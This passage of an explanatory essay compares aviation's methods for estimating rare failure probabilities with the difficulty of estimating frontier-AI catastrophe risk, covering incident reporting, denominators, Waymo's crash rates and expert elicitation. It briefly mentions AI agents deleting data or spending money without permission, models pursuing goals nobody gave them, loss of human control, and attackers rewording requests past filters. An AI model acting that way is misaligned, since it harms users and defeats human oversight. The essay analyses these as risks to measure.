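Suppose that 99% of the failures in the two-channel aircraft affect only one channel, and the other 1% have a cause that disables both. Perhaps lightning can damage both channels, or a mechanic can make the same mistake on each. The probability of losing both in a given hour is then at least

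1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

A probability of one in 10 million is 1,000 times the figure for independent failures and 100 times the target. Independent failures take up most of the fault tree but contribute about a thousandth of the total. Adding a third channel would hardly help if the same 1% of failures disabled all three. The probability would still be one in 10 million, whereas three channels with independent failures would give one in a quadrillion.

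In July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost its controls in this way over Iowa. It had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, and the crew could fly with any one of them. A fan disk in the tail engine broke apart, and the fragments cut the lines of all three systems where they ran close together. The pilots steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached an airport at Sioux City, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. Multiplying the failure rates of the three systems would have been correct for leaks and pump failures but would have missed the burst engine.

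To meet the target, the two-channel aircraft would need fewer than about one in every 11,000 channel failures to affect both channels. Engineers can make shared failures less likely by using separate power supplies, running the cables along different sides of the aircraft or buying the channels from different makers. Showing that the share is that small is much harder, for a simple statistical reason.

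### The rule of three

A record with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n. This gives the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

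Concorde had made about 80,000 flights without a fatal accident before the crash in 2000. By the rule of three, that record showed only that its fatal accident rate was below about 37 per million flights, an upper limit more than 170 times the rate for all airlines in 2025.

The same arithmetic gives the length of event-free record needed to support each level of the FAA's scales. The last column uses the FAA's figure of 18 million flight hours a year, the average for US airlines between 2009 and 2018.

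| To show that the rate per hour is below | Failure-free hours needed | Time for all US airlines to fly them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 20 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 167 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 1,667 years |

Showing through flying alone that a system fails at most once per billion hours would require every US airliner to carry it, unchanged, for 167 years without a failure. A single failure would raise the total needed to about 4.7 billion flight hours. A manufacturer that flies a new aircraft for 3,000 hours without a failure has shown only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 per hour, a limit a million times higher than the target.

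Fault trees do not avoid the problem. Engineers can measure the failure rate of each channel in a reasonable time, but the result in the example above also depends on the share of failures with a common cause, which has to be below about 1 in 11,000. By the rule of three, an engineer would have to examine about 33,000 channel failures and find none that affected both channels. At one failure in 100,000 hours, collecting them would take more than 3 billion hours of operation. The assumption of independence is thus about as hard to test as the one-in-a-billion figure itself.

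### Why testing cannot do this for software

Software does not wear out or fatigue. A bug is there from the first day, and the program fails whenever a flight produces the conditions that trigger the bug, so the failure rate depends on how often that happens.

Testing every input is also infeasible. A function that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and running them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex systems.

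An alternative is to test the program on a random sample of realistic inputs and treat its failures as random. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this approach for a system that must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to an average of 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, one computer would take more than a million years of testing, on average, to show a single failure, and 10,000 computers running side by side would take more than a century.

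Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write programs to the same specification and having the computers vote on each answer, so that the other programs could outvote one team's bug. An engineer could then test each program to a modest level, say one failure in 100,000 hours, and multiply the failure probabilities, but this again assumes that the programs fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each version through a million tests. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have by chance, with as many as eight failing at once. Some inputs are hard, and people working separately make mistakes on the same ones. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could measure how independent the programs were at the level aviation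 needs, because the measurement would take as long as testing the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a reasonable person should believe after watching a program run without failure. If the person had no prior view about its reliability, and it has run for t hours, then the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about

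t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a one in a million chance of lasting a billion more. Someone could be more confident if they already strongly believed the program was good, perhaps because a skilled team wrote it or an earlier version worked well. But to conclude after a few thousand hours of testing that the failure rate is one in a billion per hour, they would have to be nearly sure of that figure beforehand. The estimate would then come almost entirely from their prior belief.

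Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, including the quality of the development process and mathematical proof, and found that none could support such a claim either. They left open the possibility that software could have such low failure rates. A program may even have no bugs at all, but its makers cannot show this to one part in a billion. Designers can, however, limit how much depends on the software, for example by giving the crew a simpler backup system.

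### Assurance without a failure rate

Aviation regulators allowed complex software in aircraft, but nobody could measure its failure rate, so they asked manufacturers for evidence about how it was built. The FAA defines this approach, called development assurance, as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, the design and the implementation.

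The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. It sets five levels based on the worst effect a software error could have. At higher levels, the developer must meet more objectives, and someone other than the person who did the work must check more of them.

| Worst effect | Probability allowed for system failures, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
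|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million or less | B | 69 |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C | 62 |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 |

At level A, the developer must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the developer needs at least three tests: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the aircraft is low, and one in which only the wheels are up.

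The table's second and fourth columns measure different things, because the probabilities apply only to failures of the system's physical parts. The standard rules out using a software level as a failure rate, so level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. In the fault tree, engineers assign failure probabilities to the hardware and rely on the quality of the development process for the software. This avoids giving a number for something nobody can measure, but there is no direct evidence of how much safer level A software is than level B, so the difference between them is a matter of professional judgement.

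The FAA also leaves out probabilities elsewhere. It decided that so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine how likely one is, so for equipment such as escape slides it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. The analysis also excludes sabotage. The FAA doesn't think it feasible to put a probability on mistakes by crews and mechanics either. Instead, the manufacturer has to check, with pilots and other specialists, that the crew will notice the warning and have time to act. If so, the manufacturer can assume in its analysis that the crew will do both. In its forecast for the 737 MAX, by contrast, the FAA assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail.

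### The rule against single failures

Under the FAA's strictest requirement, designers must assume that any single part or connection can fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. If a jammed valve could bring down the aircraft, the design is unacceptable even if the valve is calculated to jam only once in a trillion hours, which is 1,000 times less often than the target allows. The designer has to add a second valve or find another way for the aircraft to survive the jam.

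In the early years of aviation, before the billion-hour target, engineers judged systems by asking whether a single fault could cause a disaster. As aircraft came to depend on more systems, and more complex ones, this test was no longer enough, and in 1982 the FAA began to assign probabilities to system failures. It kept the single-fault rule, so a design has to pass both tests.

A single failure also includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Two channels with a common cause of failure therefore count as one, and a design cannot pass merely because nobody has thought of a way for both channels to fail together. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for instance where a failure is so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. Separate rules cover some hazards, such as engine disks that burst.

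It may seem wasteful to require a second valve when the first should last a trillion hours. The argument for doing so is that the calculation may be wrong, and that this is far more likely than the failure it describes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An estimate of a tiny probability is only good if the argument behind it is sound, so a reader should also consider what the probability would be if the argument were flawed:

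likelihood = (chance the analysis is sound × its estimate) + (chance it is flawed × the likelihood if it is flawed)

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the valve analysis contains a serious mistake, such as a wrong figure for the strength of the metal, and that if it does, the valve jams once in a million hours. The second term is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion, while the first is one in a trillion. The overall likelihood is about 1,000 times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculated likelihood ten times lower would change the overall likelihood very little. A second valve of a different design would help, because a mistake about the first would no longer be enough to cause a crash.

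The single-failure rule still leaves room for judgement, because it applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. On the 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. According to the NTSB's 2019 review, Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The rule therefore did not require a second sensor, and the system could pass with a much higher probability of failure than a catastrophic rating would have allowed. After the two crashes, Congress instructed the FAA to press manufacturers to document clearly how such systems can fail and how quickly pilots will respond, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

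## Why frontier AI has no comparable rate

Aviation estimates start from something people have counted, even when nobody has seen the event being estimated, such as the loss of both flight control channels. Frontier AI developers have no equivalent counts for a catastrophe. This is partly because the technology is young, and better reporting would fill some of the gaps. Other gaps come from how companies build and release AI models, or from the nature of the harms, and more years of data would not fill them. The argument has seven premises, some much stronger than others.

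### No catastrophe to count

Frontier AI has not caused a catastrophe, so the numerator of its catastrophe rate is zero. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies the lack of relevant historical data as an obstacle to measuring the risk of losing control of AI systems.

A record without catastrophes is some evidence that frontier AI is safe, though limited. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have released 60 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the risk per release is then below about 3/60, or 5%, with 95% confidence. This is enough to rule out the most pessimistic estimates, because if each release had carried a 10% risk, the chance of 60 releases without a catastrophe would have been about 0.2%.

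But 5% is very high for a catastrophe. If developers released 20 such models a year at a risk of 5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be 64%, and the clean record could not rule out a risk that high. Showing that the risk was below 1% per release would take 300 clean releases, or 15 years at that pace. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 1,500 years. A flight is over when the aircraft lands, but people can go on using a downloaded model for years, so a release counted as clean may still cause harm later.

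### What people have to report

Analysts can learn from less serious aviation events because the law requires people to report them and common categories make it possible to count them. Such a system has only just begun for AI.

The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The official reporting form dates from 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Article 73 covers AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk. When the European Commission issued draft guidance on this duty, it gave August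 2026 as the starting date. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an incident is serious under Article 73 if it leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

These reports will not form a public record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two kinds of report go to different authorities and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. It also objects that the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

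California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a handful of frontier developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. The law exempts individual reports from the state's public records act (Counsel Stack). The office must publish a yearly summary, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will be anonymous, so readers will not learn which models were responsible (CalMatters, 2025).

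New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. When the governor first signed the act, the announcement described a 72-hour deadline for developers to report a safety incident, CIO Dive reported. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports.

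Two public databases cover many more kinds of harm. The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of news reports, grouped by event. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It also collects news stories, but includes hazards, meaning dangers that have not yet caused harm, as well as incidents.

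| Scheme | What it counts | Who can see the records | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI systems | National authorities | None |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State officials; the public gets an anonymous yearly summary | None |
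| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same events as in California | State officials | None |
| AI Incident Database | Harms in news reports | Everyone | None |
| OECD monitor | Harms and hazards in news reports | Everyone | None |

The EU does separately require developers to monitor their models after release, but it specifies no method for turning the results into a rate.

### How much the databases miss

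A raw count of AI incidents has the same defect as the number of reports in NASA's voluntary scheme, because it depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm and how often somebody reports the harm. Mengesha and colleagues showed how much the count can differ from the actual harm. They asked how many conversations there were in which a user in the United States sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

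The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Two of the twelve covered whole platforms, and counting the conversations they described raised the 2025 estimate from a few cases to between 10,014 and 110,025. The OECD monitor had 85 matching entries over the two years, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, five victims remained. Using company figures and surveys, the researchers estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

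The gaps are also uneven. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that public databases probably under-count harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, because there is rarely a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. An incident count cannot show whether OpenAI's products are more dangerous than others or simply have more users and more journalists watching them.

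Aviation's voluntary reports are unrepresentative too, but aviation also has near-complete accident counts and recordings from ordinary flights. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can still be reliable where levels are not, since a constant bias cancels out when comparing one year with the next. This helps only if the bias is constant, and press interest in AI is unlikely to stay constant. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to correct for this by using Google search volumes as a measure of public attention and by modelling the delay between an event and its report, which can be months.

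Incomplete records are the easiest of the seven problems to fix, because legislators could widen the reporting duties and publish the totals. That would produce a good count of lesser events, but calculating a rate would still require a denominator.

### Conversations, tasks, agent-hours or releases

Aviation counts either flights or flight hours, depending on the hazard. For AI there are at least four candidate units: the conversation, the task, the agent-hour (an hour in which an AI system works on its own with software tools) and the model release. No standard specifies which to use. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have published broad, anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure overall is limited.

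A determined analyst can build a denominator from public scraps. For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues did it in four steps.

1. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
2. The researchers estimated that weekly users of all chatbots in the United States grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
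3. Applying the 0.15% to all these users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI had also published test results for several models. From these the researchers took the share of undesired responses to be 60% until July 2025, 20% for the next two months and 8% after that.

On these figures, the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, but the number that went badly rose by two-thirds. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probability that exposure rose while the harm rate fell was 59%.

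This is a serious attempt, and it shows that the denominator can be estimated for common harms. But the numerator was calculated, not counted, by multiplying the denominator by a failure share from one company's tests. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the 60% for 2024 is an assumption introduced at step 4. In the FAA's terms, the result is closer to analytical data than to empirical data. It also rests on the assumption that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT.

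The choice of unit matters even more for a catastrophe. If the 60 releases in the earlier illustration have handled a trillion conversations in total, the rule of three puts the risk below 5% per release and below 3 in a trillion per conversation. The per-conversation bound is more than 300 times smaller than aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour, so a developer who quoted it would make its product appear safer than an airliner.

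Both bounds come from the same record, and they agree for an average release, which handled about 16.7 billion conversations (16.7 billion × 3 in a trillion is 5%). They differ only when the future differs from the past. If the next model handles ten times as many conversations as the average, the bound per release is still 5%, but the bound per conversation allows a risk of about 39%. Which bound is right depends on how the harm would happen.

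| Kind of harm | Unit that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical or emotional advice to one person | Conversation | Each conversation is a new chance of harm |
| An AI agent deletes data or spends money without permission | Task or agent-hour | Longer work gives more chances to go wrong |
| Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Attempt by someone who means harm | A billion harmless conversations add nothing to the exposure |
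| A new model has a dangerous ability, or pursues goals that nobody gave it | Release | Every copy has the same ability and the same goals |

The harms in the first two rows could have real rates if companies published their usage figures. The catastrophes that worry governments are mostly in the last two, where the relevant number is either unknown or very small. Even those rows don't fit the catastrophes perfectly, because heavier use probably makes a release riskier. A model with bad goals may need a good opportunity to act on them, and more agent-hours would give it more opportunities.

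### Each release differs from the last

Using 60 releases as 60 trials assumes that each release carried the same risk. Developers release new models largely because they can do things the old ones could not, and the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible are likely to be among the latest. An analyst learns nothing about the risk from a model that can help someone build a biological weapon by observing models that cannot. If only the last five of the 60 releases were capable enough to matter, the upper bound on the risk rises from 5% to about 45%.

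A model also changes after release, as companies connect it to new tools, let it work for longer and adjust its filters. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will, so the released model may be able to do things that nobody tested.

Aircraft change too, so the difference between aviation and AI is best seen as one of degree. The Boeing 737 has gone through many versions since the 1960s, and regulators do not discard its record each time. Successive AI models from one company likewise come from similar methods and staff, so the good behaviour of one is some evidence about the next. But an airliner type flies millions of hours in nearly the same form, while a frontier model may be replaced after only a few months. The 737 MAX also showed the risk of relying on an earlier version's record, because the danger came from what had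 changed.

### Copies of one model share their faults

A company can run a very large number of copies of the same model at once, which creates the risk of an extreme form of common-cause failure. Suppose a company runs a million copies, and the average copy fails dangerously on one day in a million. If the copies fail independently, about one will fail each day. After ten years the company will have logged about 3,650 failures, which is plenty to learn from, and large numbers of copies will almost never fail together.

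Suppose instead that all the copies share one flaw, and that the conditions that trigger it arise on one day in a million. The failure rate per copy is the same, but all million copies fail on the same day, about once every 2,700 years. After ten years, there is a 99.6% chance that the log contains no failures. An analyst who looked only at the logs would think the second company much safer.

Most failures probably fall between these extremes. The copies receive different requests, so ordinary mistakes are scattered, much like engine failures in a fleet. A company can also correct or withdraw all the copies it hosts together, which is far quicker than modifying hundreds of aircraft. However, it must notice the fault in time, and it cannot do the same for models that people have downloaded.

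### Attackers adapt

Unlike bad weather in aviation, a person who wants to misuse an AI model will look for the weakest point in its safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests in a test. An attacker who finds a wording that gets through can reuse it and share it, so the filter could stop almost none of the next thousand attempts.

Misuse is also hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues write that their method assumes risk builds up passively through recorded use, but attackers do not disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported. When the researchers applied the method to cyberattacks and to deepfake scams, which use realistic fake video or audio, they could not tell whether the rate was rising or falling. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by using a whole population as the denominator, because nobody knows how many people the fraudsters tried to deceive.

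Insurers nonetheless price cover against burglary and car theft, whose perpetrators also adapt. Those rates work because there are many thieves, most of them use familiar methods, and insurers can revise their prices every year as claims come in. An AI-assisted biological attack might depend on one or two capable people, and insurers would have no earlier claims showing that their methods had changed.

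### Events that cannot be repeated

Aviation regulators use accidents to improve their risk estimates. After the second 737 MAX crash, for example, the FAA could reassess the risk and ground the fleet. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, they would learn that their estimate had been wrong but could no longer act on what they had learned.

Not every catastrophe is of this kind. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a power grid, investigators could still study it, and regulators could change the rules. After several such attacks, analysts might be able to estimate a rate. The premise is conclusive only for irreversible losses, but errors about those losses would also do the most harm.

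Some writers think the record is misleading even as evidence of past safety. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that people would find no extinction in their past whether the risk had been high or low, because they can only look back from a world in which humanity survived. A simple reading of the record could therefore make extinction-level events, such as giant asteroid impacts, seem rarer than they are. Critics dispute that this creates a bias, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, who rejects the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). On this view, survival remains evidence of low risk because it is more probable if the risk was low. Most AI catastrophes would leave plenty of people to record them, so the dispute matters mainly for extinction.

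### Driverless cars do have a rate

The seven premises do not apply to everything that uses AI. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
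| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The crash counts are good because federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report every crash with an alleged injury or an inflated airbag. The human rates were harder to establish. Waymo's researchers took crashes from police records, kept only those on the kinds of road that its taxis use, and gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. They also raised the injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo chose these methods itself, but an independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against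 4.06 for human drivers.

The figure for the worst crashes is less precise because it is based on only about three crashes, 55 (95%) fewer than human drivers would have had. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.03 per million miles. Even the top of that range is well below the human rate of 0.21.

Deaths alone take much longer to measure. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same logic as the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take twelve and a half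 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo has only now approached 275 million miles, and did so by running a commercial service instead of a test fleet.

Most of these premises don't hold for Waymo's taxis. Crashes happen often enough to count, the law requires reports, the mile is an accepted unit, and Waymo knows how many miles its cars have driven. A crash is also local, so the other cars keep running and engineers can study what went wrong. So far, few people have a motive to attack a taxi. The premises about releases and copies still partly hold, because Waymo changes its software and its cars have much the same faults. The rates therefore describe scattered crashes and don't measure the risk that a single bug or intrusion would affect the whole fleet in one day. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it doesn't support claims about driving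 on them.

### The dispute over reference classes

When an event has no rate of its own, an analyst can look for one among similar events. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this cannot work for human extinction caused by AI. Their article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, places predictions on a scale according to how well past data can guide them. Coin tosses are at one end, since past tosses are an excellent guide. Car insurance comes next, where a different choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are further along. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could be classed as a failed negotiation, a country leaving an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

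Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much harder to find a reference class for extinction from AI than for these cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but they think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans and whether humans would lose control of it. They accept that the difference is one of degree, since no reference class is ever clearly correct.

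Scientists can estimate how often an asteroid impact would end a civilisation, although nobody has observed one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases. A fault tree similarly calculates the rate of a rare event from measured rates of common ones. No comparable law relates the frequency of small AI failures to that of large ones.

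The argument is strongest for extinction. Some of the other feared catastrophes have closer precedents, such as past cyberattacks on power grids or attempts at biological terrorism. Records of those events could supply a rate for the world without advanced AI, but the analyst would still have to estimate, without help from those records, how much an AI model adds.

Freitas-Groff tries to build reference classes anyway in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The paper collects events that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) surpassing people might resemble, measures how often they ended badly, and averages the results.

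| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a more intelligent one appears | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Extinction from an invention that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Extinction from a known threat, such as an asteroid or a supernova | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Extinction from AI systems of the kind that already exist | 0 | 0.104% | 0.07% |

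The chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 comes out between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. The row on inventions shows how much the estimate depends on the counting. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from a formula for events that have not happened, 0.5/(n + 1) for n inventions. The lowest estimate in that row corresponds to about 81 inventions and the highest to about seven, as one would expect if somebody had sorted the same inventions into broad categories. The estimate differs by a factor of ten even though the history is the same.

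Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and admits that it needed many subjective decisions. A familiar objection is that each side will choose the reference class that suits it, a practice nicknamed "reference-class tennis". The reply is that some classes are more plausible than others, the spread across them is informative, and the exercise at least shows which comparison a pessimist depends on (in this case, what humans did to other animals). Forecasting research also supports starting from the record of similar cases and adjusting from there.

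This is a fair defence of the method as a starting point for discussion, but the result is of little use in a risk matrix. Even the top of the range, a 1 in 6 chance by 2070, is equivalent to about one event in 250 years, which is "Improbable" on the calendar scale in the FAA's Order 8040.4C. The bottom of the range is "Extremely Improbable". The FAA designed those bands for accidents that kill at most a few hundred people, so the label would not make a 1 in 6 chance of extinction tolerable.

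### Harms that nobody has imagined

A reference class can't supply a rate for an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those they have not yet imagined. In most fields the last group is small. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and needs only its probability. With frontier AI, the list of things that could go wrong is itself incomplete. Analysts who rely on the record also risk assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that could happen, which Nassim Taleb has called the Lucretius problem.

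They propose lengthening the list systematically. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The organisers publish the results and repeat the process with a new story, while everyone also takes account of real events. The proposal is based on an exercise under the US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular day, with the wind from the southwest. No such attack has taken place. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI equivalent in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

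They also show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, repeating this process gives better estimates than waiting for events to happen. One demanding assumption is that the organisers record every imagined event in full and never forget it. The authors also expect detailed stories to restrain exaggerated fears, because a story with many specific steps should receive a low probability. But in experiments in the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, which gives some reason to doubt this.

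The terrorism exercise is also a better precedent for severity than for likelihood. Insurers calculate how much they would lose, based on the buildings and workers they cover near that corner, but they do not estimate how likely the bomb is. Underwriters who had to put a probability on the subway attack would have no claims history to use, so they would have to rely on their own judgement.

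## Expert judgement as a substitute

When there is no record of past events to count, an organisation can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probability estimates from specialists. Each specialist answers the same precise question separately, and the organisers decide in advance how to combine the answers into one figure. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from a fraction of a percent to tens of percent. The FAA limits the use of opinion only for the very rarest events, so its limit would not exclude these estimates. However, it is hard to show that they are better than guesses.

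### From a question to a number

Most protocols begin by framing the question. People could disagree about whether "AI caused a catastrophe", so the organisers specify the harm, the dates and the evidence that will settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes one wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey, in which panelists estimated when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Institute decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

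Wording changes the answers too. When Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed AI researchers, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction varied between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was asked. Organisers can also misread their own question. One LEAP item asked panelists to predict which scenario of AI progress the panel would choose in 2030. After critics found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the answers, the Institute revised its report and the announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*.

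The organisers then break the question into parts that experts can judge more easily. Suppose they want the annual probability that someone uses AI to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts might estimate that ten people a year seriously try, that 2% of them make a dangerous agent, and that 5% of releases kill that many people. The estimated probability is then 10 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1% a year. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a similar simple model, based on historical cases and expert estimates. It puts the annual probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack.

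Splitting the question into factors shows where experts disagree. Two experts whose totals differ tenfold may disagree only about how many people try. But errors in the factors also multiply, so if each of the three is twice too high, the total is eight times too high. The total also leaves out any route to the harm that nobody put in the model.

Each expert next answers alone and gives reasons. Answering alone protects against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. If a famous professor opens a meeting with "5%", many of the other answers will probably be near 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Many organisers also ask for a range before a best estimate, because people who begin with a best estimate tend to make the range too narrow.

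The organisers then show everybody the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. Someone who said 20% may discover that a colleague who said 0.1% was thinking only of deliberate attacks. Revision should remove such disagreements, but it can also produce agreement for bad reasons if people move towards the middle because it looks safe. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, repeats the anonymous answers, feedback and revision over several rounds. The last step is to combine the answers that still differ.

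### Five experts and three averages

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next year at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The organisers could combine these answers by taking the median (the middle answer), the arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) or the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product).

| Method | Combined estimate | If the lowest expert says 0.0001% instead | If the highest expert says 40% instead |
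|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Geometric mean | 0.63% | 0.25% | 0.72% |

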